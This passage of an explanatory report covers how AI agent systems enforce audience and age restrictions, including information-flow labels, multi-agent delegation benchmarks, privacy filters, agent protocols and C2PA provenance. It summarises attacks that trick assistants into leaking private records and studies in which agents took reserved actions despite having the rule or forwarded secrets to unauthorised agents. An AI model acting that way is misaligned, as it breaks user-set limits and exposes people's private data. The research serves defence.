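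The office results depend strongly on the kind of data involved:

| Data that the office task needed | Runs completed with approvals | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The perfect score for trusted, confidential data is less impressive than it looks, because Flowsh's test policy included robust declassification, which let the agent send such data to any website as long as everything it had read was trusted. Kim and colleagues say that an administrator can remove this exception. They expect that this may require more approvals and reduce the work an agent can finish alone, but they did not measure these effects.

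Flowsh's labels are also coarse. It counts every file a command opens as an input, even if the command never reads the contents. If a command opens a confidential file at the very end, Flowsh also restricts the files that the command wrote earlier. These errors are on the safe side, but they produce more cases like Ben's harmless sentence.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The code that compares labels gives the same answer every time, but the answer is only as good as the information it receives. Three things have to be right:

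- The labels. For emails, Costa and colleagues could infer the reader set from the sender and recipients. A note that somebody typed without setting any permissions has no such list. Flowsh gives unlabelled files a default label. APPA marks their label as unknown and blocks a message that depends on it unless a registered program can establish the label.
- The tools. Kolluri and colleagues trust the tools to do what they claim. If a "save draft" tool also posts the draft to a public page, the check will compare the reader set with the wrong audience.
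- The recipients. An email address may belong to a mailing list, and a group chat may gain members. Flowsh identifies an audience by web address, so an administrator can record that a certain site belongs to Alice, but Flowsh can't tell who else logs in there.

As with shared links, the guarantee ends once Ana receives the comparison of the two files, because she can copy it into an email.

### Leaks through meaning and timing

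A message can reveal a secret without containing any of it. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that FIDES controls explicit flows, in which the data itself ends up in the output. Suppose Ana tells the agent to send file A to Ben only if file B shows that the project will go ahead. Ben may read file A, so the FIDES check passes. But if Ben knows about the instruction, he learns something about file B from whether file A arrives. SPA catches this because it gives every step inside an "if" the label of the condition, so it would reject Ana's plan before opening either file. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee this strong too restrictive for FIDES.

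*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks through meaning in personal assistants that hold other people's private records. It focuses on defences in which the assistant's own model decides whether a disclosure is appropriate. Some attacks presented the request as routine shared work, so the model did not recognise that it sought private information. In another, the assistant wrote nothing private, but what it left unchanged in a shared document revealed which facts were true. The new attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of private items against a defence that had let through at most 3.0% in earlier attacks.

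Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, puts ordinary code between the assistant and its tools, and the assistant cannot skip it. In the shared-work attack, it cut the share of leaked items from 52.2% to 0.5%. But the code relies on a second, isolated model to compare outgoing text with the private records and decide whether the text is safe to release. The researchers' proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes cases where this model is wrong. Across all their tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items, which is very good for a privacy filter but weaker than "proof" might suggest.

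Shim and colleagues also argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because its language model performs all the enforcement. But Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, say that the model proposes an action and separate code checks the labels. Their account is more convincing on this point because they set out the checking procedure line by line, while Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES.

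A strict reader-set check should stop most of these leaks, including those through meaning. Once the assistant has read a private record, everything it writes inherits the record's label, whether it is a quotation, a paraphrase or a decision about which lines to delete. The check does not have to interpret the text, but it must count a deletion in a shared document as sending something. The assistant could then no longer edit that document at all, even to correct a spelling mistake. FlowSeal uses a model because a model can recognise that such a correction is harmless. Leaks through meaning are therefore mainly a danger where a system loosens its labels, and using a model to decide when to loosen them brings back some of the uncertainty that the labels removed.

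*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for keeping that decision in fixed rules where possible. An engineer can explain why a rule blocked a message and check the rule against a specification. Tightening a rule also can't accidentally permit something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it responds to others. This argument seems right for salaries and medical records, where the permitted readers are known, but it is less persuasive for age restrictions, which usually depend on judging content.

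### Could a reader set express an age limit?

None of these tests included an age rule. They mostly measured whether an agent obeyed hostile instructions or disclosed private data. In principle the same mechanism would work for an age rule, with a reader set that contains every account the service has classified as adult. In the horror story example, the story's label would be {adults}, and the code would block the agent from sending it to a 15-year-old.

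The service should store the class rather than a list of names, and look up each recipient's age when the agent sends something. Someone who turns 18 would then gain access without anybody relabelling old stories. Classes also combine well with other restrictions. If an agent draws on a graphic accident report restricted to adults and an internal file restricted to employees, only adult employees may see the output. The service would have to treat recipients of unknown age as minors.

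Assigning the label is the harder problem. Ana's files had permissions before the agent opened them, but the model wrote the gore in the horror story, so it had no existing label. The service would have to label the story when the model writes it, either by running a classifier or by treating everything produced under adult settings as adult until something checks it. The second option is safer, but it would also keep teenagers from seeing harmless output, such as an adult's shopping list.

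Age-restricted material is easier to declassify than secrets, because a classifier can check a summary for gore without any outside record. Small leaks also matter much less for age restrictions. A teenager who learns from a blocked page that the story is violent still hasn't seen the gore, whereas one "yes" about Ben's job could reveal the whole secret.

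## What happens to a restriction when one agent hands work to another?

A restriction usually reaches the second agent only if the first one repeats it. The first agent writes a new request in its own words and may leave out who is allowed to see the result. The second agent can also receive the restriction and break it, so the more reliable designs have ordinary software check the restriction whenever information moves. Those checks stop working once the information reaches an agent run by another company.

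Suppose Maya, the finance chief, asks an agent for a budget memo that her whole team can read. She tells it to take the total payroll cost from the salary schedule, but to show individual salaries only to Priya, the head of personnel.

1. The coordinating agent asks a research agent to get this year's payroll costs from the salary schedule. It asks a writing agent to draft the memo and save it in the team's folder.
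2. The research agent returns the total, along with a table of what each person earns.
3. The coordinating agent forwards this reply to the writing agent.
4. The writing agent adds the table as an appendix. Tom, an analyst who can't open the salary schedule, reads it in the folder.

Both workers did what the coordinating agent asked. Maya's condition was in her own message, which neither of them received.

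### Rules lost without an attack

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 office tasks for AI agents to measure how often delegation goes wrong when nobody attacks the system. Each task includes preparation the agents should do and other actions that need the user's approval. For example, an agent may have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, even though it has a fax tool. Most tasks also contain sensitive information that only a stated audience may see.

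The researchers compared a single agent, a network of peers that pass work to one another, and a hierarchy in which supervisors delegate to workers. These are the averages for five models:

| Share of tasks | Single agent | Peer network | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents finished all the required work | 85.1% | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Agents took a reserved action | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11.7% |
| Sensitive content reached the wrong audience | 0.5% | 3.1% | 8.4% |

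The last row, calculated from the results for each model, is the closest to an audience-dependent restriction but also the least certain. A language model judged these disclosures, and in a check against human labels, 22% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash also accounts for over 90% of the peer-network figure.

Agents took reserved actions more often in deeper hierarchies, rising from 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of lost constraints were lost at the first handoff.

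But losing the rule explains only some of the violations. In the deepest hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a weakened or missing constraint in 1.3%. Unless the judge overlooked many such losses, most of the workers that took reserved actions had the rule and broke it.

By contrast, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the constraint in 44.7% of runs but took reserved actions in only 0.6%, apparently because the workers were cautious even without the constraint. In hierarchies, replacing Sol's workers with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano raised the rate of reserved actions from 1.0% to 24.9%. A company that tests only its best model could miss a problem that appears when that model delegates to cheaper ones.

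### The seven channels

Researchers look for leaks in seven channels, which El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, defined for teams of agents:

| Channel | Example from Maya's memo |
|---|---|
| Final output | The reply that Maya reads |
| Messages between agents | The research agent's reply with the salary table |
| Tool inputs | The text that the writing agent sends to the tool that saves files |
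| Tool outputs | The rows that the salary schedule returns |
| Shared memory | A note that the other agents can read later |
| Logs | A record of each step, which engineers may read |
| Artifacts | The memo file in the team's folder |

A company that checks only the final output can miss restricted information passed between agents. In one healthcare workflow that researchers audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that disclosed nothing restricted, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

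AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. The researchers measured three of the channels through which information can leak, in 4,979 runs with five models. Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final output but exposed more information internally. In teams of agents, 27.2% of final outputs leaked something, compared with 43.2% for single agents, but messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and shared memory in 46.7%.

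In the paper's summary, the figure for violations that output-only audits miss is 41.7%. This is a share of all runs, calculated by subtracting the 27.2% that leaked in the final output from the 68.9% that leaked through any of the three channels. An auditor who read only the final output would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked.

These rates measure exposure rather than harm. A message counts as a leak if it contains a field that the task didn't need, even when both agents belong to the same company. Half the scenarios included an attack, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

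### More agents, more recipients

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026) uses 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios to test how an agent team's structure affects who receives a secret. The researchers varied the number of agents and which of them could message each other, but kept the tasks, secrets and access rules the same. The rules did not allow any agent added to the original pair to receive the secret.

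In runs without an attack, using the model Qwen3-32B, the secret reached at least one added agent this often:

| Structure | Agents | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peers | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peers | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peers | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The 0% is true by definition, because a team of two has no added agents. The highest figure for Qwen3-32B, 52.2%, comes from the hierarchy with an adversary inside the system. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so larger teams did not leak in many more scenarios, but their leaks reached the added agents.

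The absolute rates should be read with some caution. The paper also counts secrets that reached any unauthorised recipient, including the original agents, and reports a rate of 84.3% even for the team of two. By the paper's definitions, this should not exceed the share with any unauthorised disclosure. The comparisons between structures are probably more reliable.

The effect appeared with other models, but its size varied. In the larger teams, GPT-5-mini disclosed secrets to added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%. In the hierarchy, Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as phone numbers or salaries, but it forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time.

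The software connecting the agents mattered even more. With the same model and scenarios, leak rates ranged from 43.4% in the framework AutoGen to 0.29% in Google's ADK. How a framework passes information along may explain part of the variation. In AutoGen's hierarchy, an added agent received the secret in 34.0% of runs when it was one step away from the agent that had it, but in only 2.8% when the secret had to go through an intermediate agent. Each agent has to repeat the secret in a new message, and some leave it out, just as they can also leave out the rule that protects it. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, and the extra step made little difference.

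Agents were most likely to disclose a secret when another agent asked them to confirm it. They did so in 25.9% of these exchanges, compared with at most 2.7% of any other kind. A filter that searches messages for sensitive text can miss these disclosures, because a reply such as "yes, that's right" confirms the secret without repeating it.

### Detect, decide, transform

The researchers also built a filter, RECONS, that checks each message or tool call before it goes any further:

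1. Detect. The filter searches for sensitive values with fixed patterns, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a language model that looks for the same meaning in other words.
2. Decide. It looks up whether the recipient may have each value it has found. If it can't identify the recipient, it uses a general list of permitted fields.
3. Transform. It leaves authorised values alone. It replaces an unauthorised account number with an encrypted one in the same format, replaces a name with a pseudonym, and rewrites or removes sensitive prose.

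If RECONS checked the research agent's reply, Priya's agent could receive the salary table while the writing agent received a version without the real figures.

Without a filter, unauthorised recipients could read 96.7% of the values that the rules withheld from them. The researchers compared RECONS with Presidio, an open-source privacy filter, and with blanket redaction, which removes every sensitive value it detects:

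| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS preserves much more useful information than blanket redaction, but most of this advantage does not come from checking the recipient. A list of permitted fields that was the same for everybody did almost as well (last row). The test was a weak one of recipient checks because it contained only 303 authorised disclosures, and only 10 of the 405 scenarios had a field that anyone could legitimately receive. A company with many overlapping permissions, like those in Maya's team, should benefit more from recipient checks.

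Missed detections accounted for 95.5% of the remaining forbidden disclosures. The filter can restrict only the values it detects, so any it misses pass through unchanged. Even if RECONS had handled every detected value perfectly, about 27.9% of forbidden disclosures would have remained.

Sensitive prose was the hardest to detect. RECONS left 55.7% of contextual information, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, readable to unauthorised recipients, compared with 23.3% of values with a recognisable format. A sentence saying that someone has been off work since a scan has no pattern to search for. Tool inputs were also difficult, partly because they often contain a value without the words that would identify it. Reader sets avoid this problem because they don't depend on recognising the secret.

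### Do models disclose more to other agents?

A model may follow a rule less strictly when the recipient is another agent rather than a person. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah tested this in June 2026 in *The Interlocutor Effect*, using 222 scenarios and four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models the same private records and privacy policy, but changed the sentence that described the recipient.

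In plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of responses to a human and 94.8% of responses to an AI agent. When they had to answer in JSON, a structured format of named fields, the rates were 82.6% and 83.1%. All four rates are high partly because the researchers designed the requests to extract data. A test without adversarial requests produced leaks in 12% of cases.

A technical setting may be enough to make a model less careful, even when the recipient is human. In a follow-up, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to be conclusive. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm the effect.

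### Harmless pieces, forbidden whole

Checking each message separately can miss a disclosure. Suppose one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Deny Without Disabling* to explain why a system also has to check what the pieces form together. If everyone may read each half, the intersection of the two reader sets still includes everyone, so the complete code needs its own rule.

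Researchers tested their system, FlowReview, by dividing protected records among several agents so that each piece passed its own check. They then proposed 480 prohibited uses and 480 authorised ones. Checking the pieces separately let through 413 of the prohibited uses, while FlowReview, which checked the combined material, let through none. Each method allowed 459 of the authorised uses.

Zhang and colleagues count a pair of uses as a success only if the system blocks the prohibited one and completes the authorised one. A filter that blocks everything would score zero. A filter that checked only the type of information also scored zero, because it could not distinguish two records of the same type with different permissions. Identifying the exact record and enforcing the decision in ordinary code raised the score to about 99%.

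The 413 failures do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose which pieces to pass. When models wrote their own messages from assigned pieces, another agent recovered the prohibited information in three of 60 pairs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* looked for secrets that someone could reconstruct from messages that did not disclose them, and confirmed no cases in 179,098 tests.

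FlowReview also needs a record of which pieces belong together. With 15 agents each holding a piece, it could not identify the protected record in 19 of 168 cases, although all the pieces were present. It allowed those uses by default. Blocking them would be safer but would also stop some authorised work.

### Carrying the rule with the work

The easiest way to pass on a restriction is to write it beside the content, but whether it is followed then depends on the model that reads it. Li and colleagues tested this in the meeting-summary task with three agents. The second agent either passed on everything with the private parts marked, or passed on only the public parts. With GPT-4o, marking the private parts led to fewer leaks than passing on only the public parts (5% against 15%). With Llama 3.1 70B, it led to many more (24% against 3%).

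Xu and colleagues tried having software enforce the rule. A separate agent turned the user's request into a policy that covered every tool. In one design, each delegating agent passed the policy to the next and could tighten it but not loosen it. In the other, the policy stayed in one place and the software checked every tool call against it.

| | Policy passed from agent to agent | Policy kept in one place |
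|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | None | Fewer for every set of models, but not zero |
| Required tool calls blocked | Up to 54.5% | Up to 3.5% |
| Change in tasks completed | Up to 36.3 points lower | At most 4.5 points |

The first design did badly because delegating agents could not predict which tools the workers would need, so they made the policy too strict. The second looks like the better default within one company. It might stop more reserved actions in practice than it did in the test, which automatically approved every request for confirmation.

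Permissions can also change while agents are working. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) argues that software should check authorisation every time an agent retrieves data, and record and limit each delegation. If Tom loses access to the budget halfway through a task, a check only at the start would miss the change. A check at each retrieval would catch it but might leave the task half finished. A check just before delivery would keep the result from Tom, but only after the agents had done the work.

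Tallam's paper sets out requirements without testing a complete system, but it describes failures on a working company platform. In one, the software failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace, then silently gave the session wider access. The engineers fixed this by making requests fail when that connection fails.

*MNC*, whose contracts limit each disclosure to a recipient, purpose, set of fields and lifetime, specifies what happens when an agent creates something new from the information. The new item can keep the original limits or tighten them, but never loosen them. If F is the set of permitted fields, φ the permitted onward destinations and ℓ the expiry time, the new values must satisfy:

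F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ and ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

For Maya's memo, the contract could let the writing agent receive the payroll total but use it only for the memo, send it only to the team's folder and keep it only until the task ends. The application issues the contract, so the coordinating agent does not have to remember Maya's condition. MNC also chooses the least revealing message that suffices for the task from options the application's developer has defined. Here that would be the total without the table.

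One experiment kept the text of the disclosure the same and tested forbidden later uses, such as forwarding it or reading it after it had expired. With no contract attached, 99.9% of these uses succeeded, since text alone can't stop anyone from forwarding it. With MNC, 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. With a simpler monitor that lacked MNC's method of choosing messages, 0.8% of forbidden uses succeeded, so most of the improvement came from software checking each use.

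Choosing shorter messages also made private facts harder to guess. In 600 runs with three small models, reading the agents' internal messages made an attacker 32.6 percentage points more accurate at guessing a private fact than reading the public output alone. MNC reduced this advantage to 3.5 points, and the agents completed more tasks. In 400 harder cases, where workers had to pass on some private evidence, MNC cut forbidden exposure from 58.4% to 4.2% but lowered task success from 86.5% to 68.4%.

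### What the agent protocols include

Two open standards could carry such contracts between products. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies send each other tasks and results. *The Interlocutor Effect* reports that neither standard has access controls for individual fields or a built-in way to limit disclosures to what a task needs.

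The Model Context Protocol has four standard hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The last hint could help an assistant avoid sending a salary to a public website, but none of the four specifies who may read the salary. The protocol's specification forbids host applications, the programs that run the assistant, from sending a user's resource data elsewhere without consent, but this rule is an instruction to developers and isn't attached to the data.

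A proposal called Trust and Sensitivity Annotations would go further by letting tools mark the data they return as private or sensitive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed it as a draft in March 2026. The marks would stay in force for the rest of the session, and the sensitivity level could rise but not fall. They would be a useful warning, but the next agent could not tell from "high sensitivity" whether Priya may read something and Tom may not. The project also requires software to treat existing hints as untrusted by default, since a tool's maker can write anything in them.

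A2A is easier to adapt, because anyone can publish an extension that adds new data or requirements. Someone could publish one with fields for permitted recipients, purpose, forwarding and expiry. According to the A2A documentation, an agent lists the extensions it supports on its Agent Card, a public description of what it can do, and other agents can choose to use them. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that records the steps an agent took. If that agent calls a second agent, the record can include the second agent's steps, but only if the second agent also supports the extension. An extension for audience rules would have the same gap wherever an agent in the chain didn't support it.

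### What makes another company's agent obey?

Neither protocol can force another company's agent to follow a rule it receives. A2A is designed to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, so the sender can't see what the other agent does with a salary table. MNC's guarantees assume that its monitor controls every transfer they cover, and another company would have to agree to that control. An agent can list an audience extension on its Agent Card and still not enforce it, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that an unsigned card may not even come from the agent it describes.

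A gateway can enforce some conditions before information leaves. Affinidi's *A2A protocol* documentation describes one that can require identity details from both agents and reject requests without them. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents a gateway that intercepts every Model Context Protocol tool call and applies information-flow rules. Maya's company could use such gateways to avoid sending salaries to an unknown agent. But once an approved agent has the salaries, its owner can forward them over a connection that bypasses the gateway.

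A contract can cover what happens after the handoff, with a right to audit the other company and penalties for breaking the rule. Like OpenAI's policies in the case of the talking teddy bear, it can be enforced only after somebody notices a breach. The other company's logs would help, but that company controls what goes into them.

The safest approach is to send only information that would do little harm if the other company misused it. Maya's agent can send the payroll total without the salary table, or software inside Maya's company can answer the outside agent's questions. The same approach works for age rules. If a school's agent asks for the horror story, the service can send the version it would show a teenager, unless the request comes from an adult account that the service can check itself.

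## Can signed provenance metadata carry a restriction?

Signed provenance metadata can carry an audience rule between programs that agree to keep and read it, but the main standard, C2PA, doesn't require programs to obey it. Large social media platforms also remove most provenance metadata from files people upload.

Provenance metadata is a record, stored with a file, of where the file came from and how it was made. The C2PA standard for this metadata is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include news organisations, AI companies and social media platforms. Users see C2PA records under the name Content Credentials.

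### How C2PA builds a record

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out the format. Suppose an image generator adds a record to a picture for the horror story:

1. The generator's software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might state that an AI model created the picture, and another might contain a thumbnail.
2. The software computes a hash of the picture and stores it in a further assertion. The hash leaves out the part of the file that will hold the record.
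3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key, called the signer.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file.

Any program that supports C2PA can repeat the calculations. If someone has altered the picture, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. If someone has altered an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the claim to fix this would invalidate the signature.

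If the adult crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor writes a second manifest with a new hash, an entry for the crop and a reference to the original picture as an "ingredient". It then signs the new manifest and keeps the old one beside it. Someone who later finds the picture in a poster can trace it back through each edit if every program along the way supported C2PA. A screenshot can't be traced this way because it is a new file with no manifest.

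C2PA version 2.3 extended the format to live video and plain text documents, but an agent's paraphrase or summary is a new text that needs its own record.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the assertions and that nobody has since changed them or the hashed part of the file. A trusted time stamp can also show that the certificate was valid when they were signed.

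By its own principles, C2PA checks only whether assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. It does not check whether they are true, so a company can sign a false statement and the signature will still be valid. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that C2PA can assure people that signed information is accurate.

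The signer is usually the company behind a program or device. A signature on the horror picture could therefore identify OpenAI, but it wouldn't identify the user who asked for the picture or show that the user was an adult.

A signed claim can include assertions that come from someone other than the signer and that the signer doesn't vouch for. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for software developers, calls these "gathered" assertions and says they can include information that a person typed in. If a user typed "suitable for all ages" into an editing program, the program could include those words in a validly signed record without having checked the picture.

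Unlike a sticky policy, a signature doesn't lock the data. A picture with a C2PA record opens in any image viewer, even one that doesn't support C2PA.

### Origin and audience are separate facts

Provenance metadata describes where content came from, which doesn't determine who may see it. If a generator makes a gory picture and a picture of a kitten on the same afternoon, their records may be almost identical, so a platform couldn't use the records to decide which picture to keep from a 15-year-old. A gory photograph from an ordinary camera needs the same age rule, although no AI was involved. A record showing that Maya's software drew a salary chart on Tuesday doesn't show that Tom may not see it.

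If a provenance record identifies the service that made a picture, a platform could ask that service whether the picture has a restriction. A C2PA manifest can also point to information stored on a server, such as the restriction. But C2PA's ordinary validation process does not include fetching that information, so a program could confirm that the manifest is valid without retrieving the restriction.

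### Is there a field for the audience?

C2PA has standard assertions for information such as edits, ingredients, hashes, thumbnails and time stamps, but none for an audience, an age rating or a content warning.

An older standard for licensing pictures comes closer. PLUS publishes a list of metadata fields that photographers, agencies and publishers can use to record the terms of a licence. Several of them resemble audience rules:

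| PLUS field | What it records | Why it is not a full audience rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Content Warning | That the picture contains unsuitable content | It gives a warning without setting a minimum age |
| Minor Model Age Disclosure | The age of the youngest model in the picture | It describes the person pictured, not the viewer |
| Licensee and End User | The parties to the licence | They are the customers, not everyone who may look |
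| Region Constraints | Where the licence allows use | It is free text, which software can't reliably apply |
| Data Mining | Whether others may use the picture for data mining or AI training | It doesn't restrict human viewers |

The Adult Content Warning would suit the horror picture, and Exiv2, a software library for image metadata, also recognises it. But PLUS describes all its fields as optional. Optional fields work reasonably well between an agency and a publisher because they have a contract. A social media platform that receives the picture from a stranger has no such contract and no duty under PLUS to hide it from teenagers.

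The Data Mining field in IPTC's widely used photo metadata standard shows that metadata can carry a rule about later use. IPTC (2023) adopted the field and its list of values from PLUS. The field can prohibit data mining entirely or only for certain purposes, such as training generative AI. IPTC notes that the instruction stays with the picture when someone moves the file, as long as tools don't strip the metadata. The instruction also works only if AI companies look for the field and choose to respect it.

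Services can use C2PA to sign this kind of information. Its built-in metadata assertion accepts only some PLUS fields, but CAWG's *Metadata Assertion*, a companion specification, can hold metadata that the built-in one no longer accepts. A service could also define its own metadata assertion. An earlier version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* allows custom assertions of this kind to contain any values, so a service could add "minimum age: 18" and sign it.

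The signature would then prevent anyone from changing 18 to 13 without detection. However, the rule could still fail in several ways:

- A program might not understand it. C2PA requires programs to check the hash of an unfamiliar assertion, but nothing more.
- An editor might remove it. C2PA allows "redaction", in which a program deletes an assertion from an ingredient's record and notes the deletion. The edit history and the hash of the content are exempt from redaction, but an age rule would not be.
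- Someone might delete the whole manifest, which leaves no note.
- The program might read the rule correctly but have no information about the viewer's age.

Redaction is the least serious of these, because the note identifies the type of assertion the program removed. A cautious platform could refuse to show teenagers any picture with a redacted age rule.

A signed age rule would work best within a single company, because the same company would write the rule, interpret it and hold the user's age. OpenAI, for example, could sign a rating when ChatGPT creates a picture and read it when somebody uploads the picture to another ChatGPT account. Extending this to other companies would require them to agree on the metadata field and on whose ratings to trust, because anyone with a signing key could rate a gory picture as suitable for children.

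### What happened to 17 files on four platforms

Platforms do not reliably act even on simple records of origin. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools could make only one of the two. Fifteen files contained machine-readable signs that AI had made them. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

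The researchers posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had added AI labels to 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table compares this with an earlier 2026 test by Indicator, a publication about online deception, which used only Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models. The middle column counts the September results for tools from those three companies:

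| Platform | All September uploads labelled | Those from Meta, Google and OpenAI | Indicator's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 5 of 5 | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 3 of 5 | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 4 of 5 | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 2 | About 50% |

Instagram appears to have improved a great deal. The figures for TikTok and YouTube are too small to show a trend. One extra label would change YouTube's September score by more than 12 percentage points. The researchers also posted everything from one new account in a short period, which may have affected the results.

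TikTok and YouTube both say they use C2PA metadata to detect AI content. Yet TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok, although a public checking tool could read the C2PA record in all of these files. Only Gemini's files got a label on every platform that received them. A platform that misses a standard record of AI origin would probably do worse with a custom field for the audience.

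A label can also be easy to miss. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded posts where the platforms allowed it, to see which signals would remain if someone shared the file elsewhere. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read generally survived, but only four of the 17 files had contained one. Google's tool reads SynthID, a watermark in the content itself, which helps explain why removing metadata did not destroy it.

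TikTok consistently added its own record of the AI label to downloaded files, in a form that C2PA tools could read, and YouTube did so for some files. A platform can therefore attach a signed record after processing a file, and in principle it could attach an age rule in the same way.

The researchers also examined 500 existing posts, 400 of which they found by searching for high-risk topics such as war, disasters and politicians. Experts identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, and only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%, even if the posts were a random sample. The experts counted only clear cases and may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they judged unclear or genuine had an AI label.

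Four of the deepfakes on X were age-restricted, and all four were sexual. A platform can apply this kind of audience rule based on its own assessment of the content. C2PA has no standard field that could have triggered the restriction.

### Why platforms remove metadata

Privacy is a good reason to remove metadata. The metadata for an example photograph in C2PA's documentation includes the camera's latitude, longitude, altitude and direction. If a parent posted a picture taken at home, that information could reveal the family's address. Removing all metadata protects people who don't know it exists. C2PA allows a program to remove the location and keep the camera details, but the platform would have to inspect the metadata and sign a replacement.

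File processing is another reason. Platforms shrink pictures and convert videos into several sizes for different screens and connections. Each conversion changes the file, so the original hash no longer matches. To keep a valid record, the platform must create and sign a new manifest for each version. If it converts videos only when someone watches them, it must sign the result each time or store signed copies. This takes work, but it seems manageable, judging by TikTok's downloads.

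Companies may also have little commercial reason to make the effort. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue in *AI Watermarking* (2026) that providers may expect disclosures to discourage people from using their tools. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that posts with AI labels can attract less engagement. An adults-only rule would probably hurt a platform's business more than a label does, because it would exclude part of the audience.

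Because so many programs drop these records, a missing record doesn't show where a file came from. The file may be a photograph from an old camera, an AI tool may never have added a record, or a platform may have removed the record. Susser and colleagues point out that a platform could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if all content, including human work, normally had it.

The same applies to a missing age rule. If the platform treats unmarked pictures as suitable for everyone, a teenager can see the horror picture after someone deletes its metadata. If it treats them as adults-only, it also hides nearly every holiday photograph from teenagers. The second policy would be feasible in a closed collection, such as a school's picture library, where staff could rate every picture before adding it.

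### What the law requires

New laws should make records of origin more common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their outputs, which can be metadata or watermarks. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that this duty began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The September upload test took place during that grace period, so more files may carry marks now.

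Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so many social media users may have no duty to add a label.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, content counts as a deepfake if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appears authentic or truthful. A picture of a dragon would generally not qualify, but a realistic picture of a murder might if people could mistake it for a real photograph. The kinds of people who may see the content help determine whether it needs a label, but any label is the same for adults and teenagers.

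A code of practice supports compliance with these duties and includes standard EU icons for AI labels. Neither the guidelines nor the code treats an AI label as an age limit.

The Digital Services Act covers content after publication. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms keep these labels when people reshare content. The downloaded files suggest labels often disappear once content leaves a platform. This does not establish a breach, since the guidelines are recommendations and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not assess legal compliance.

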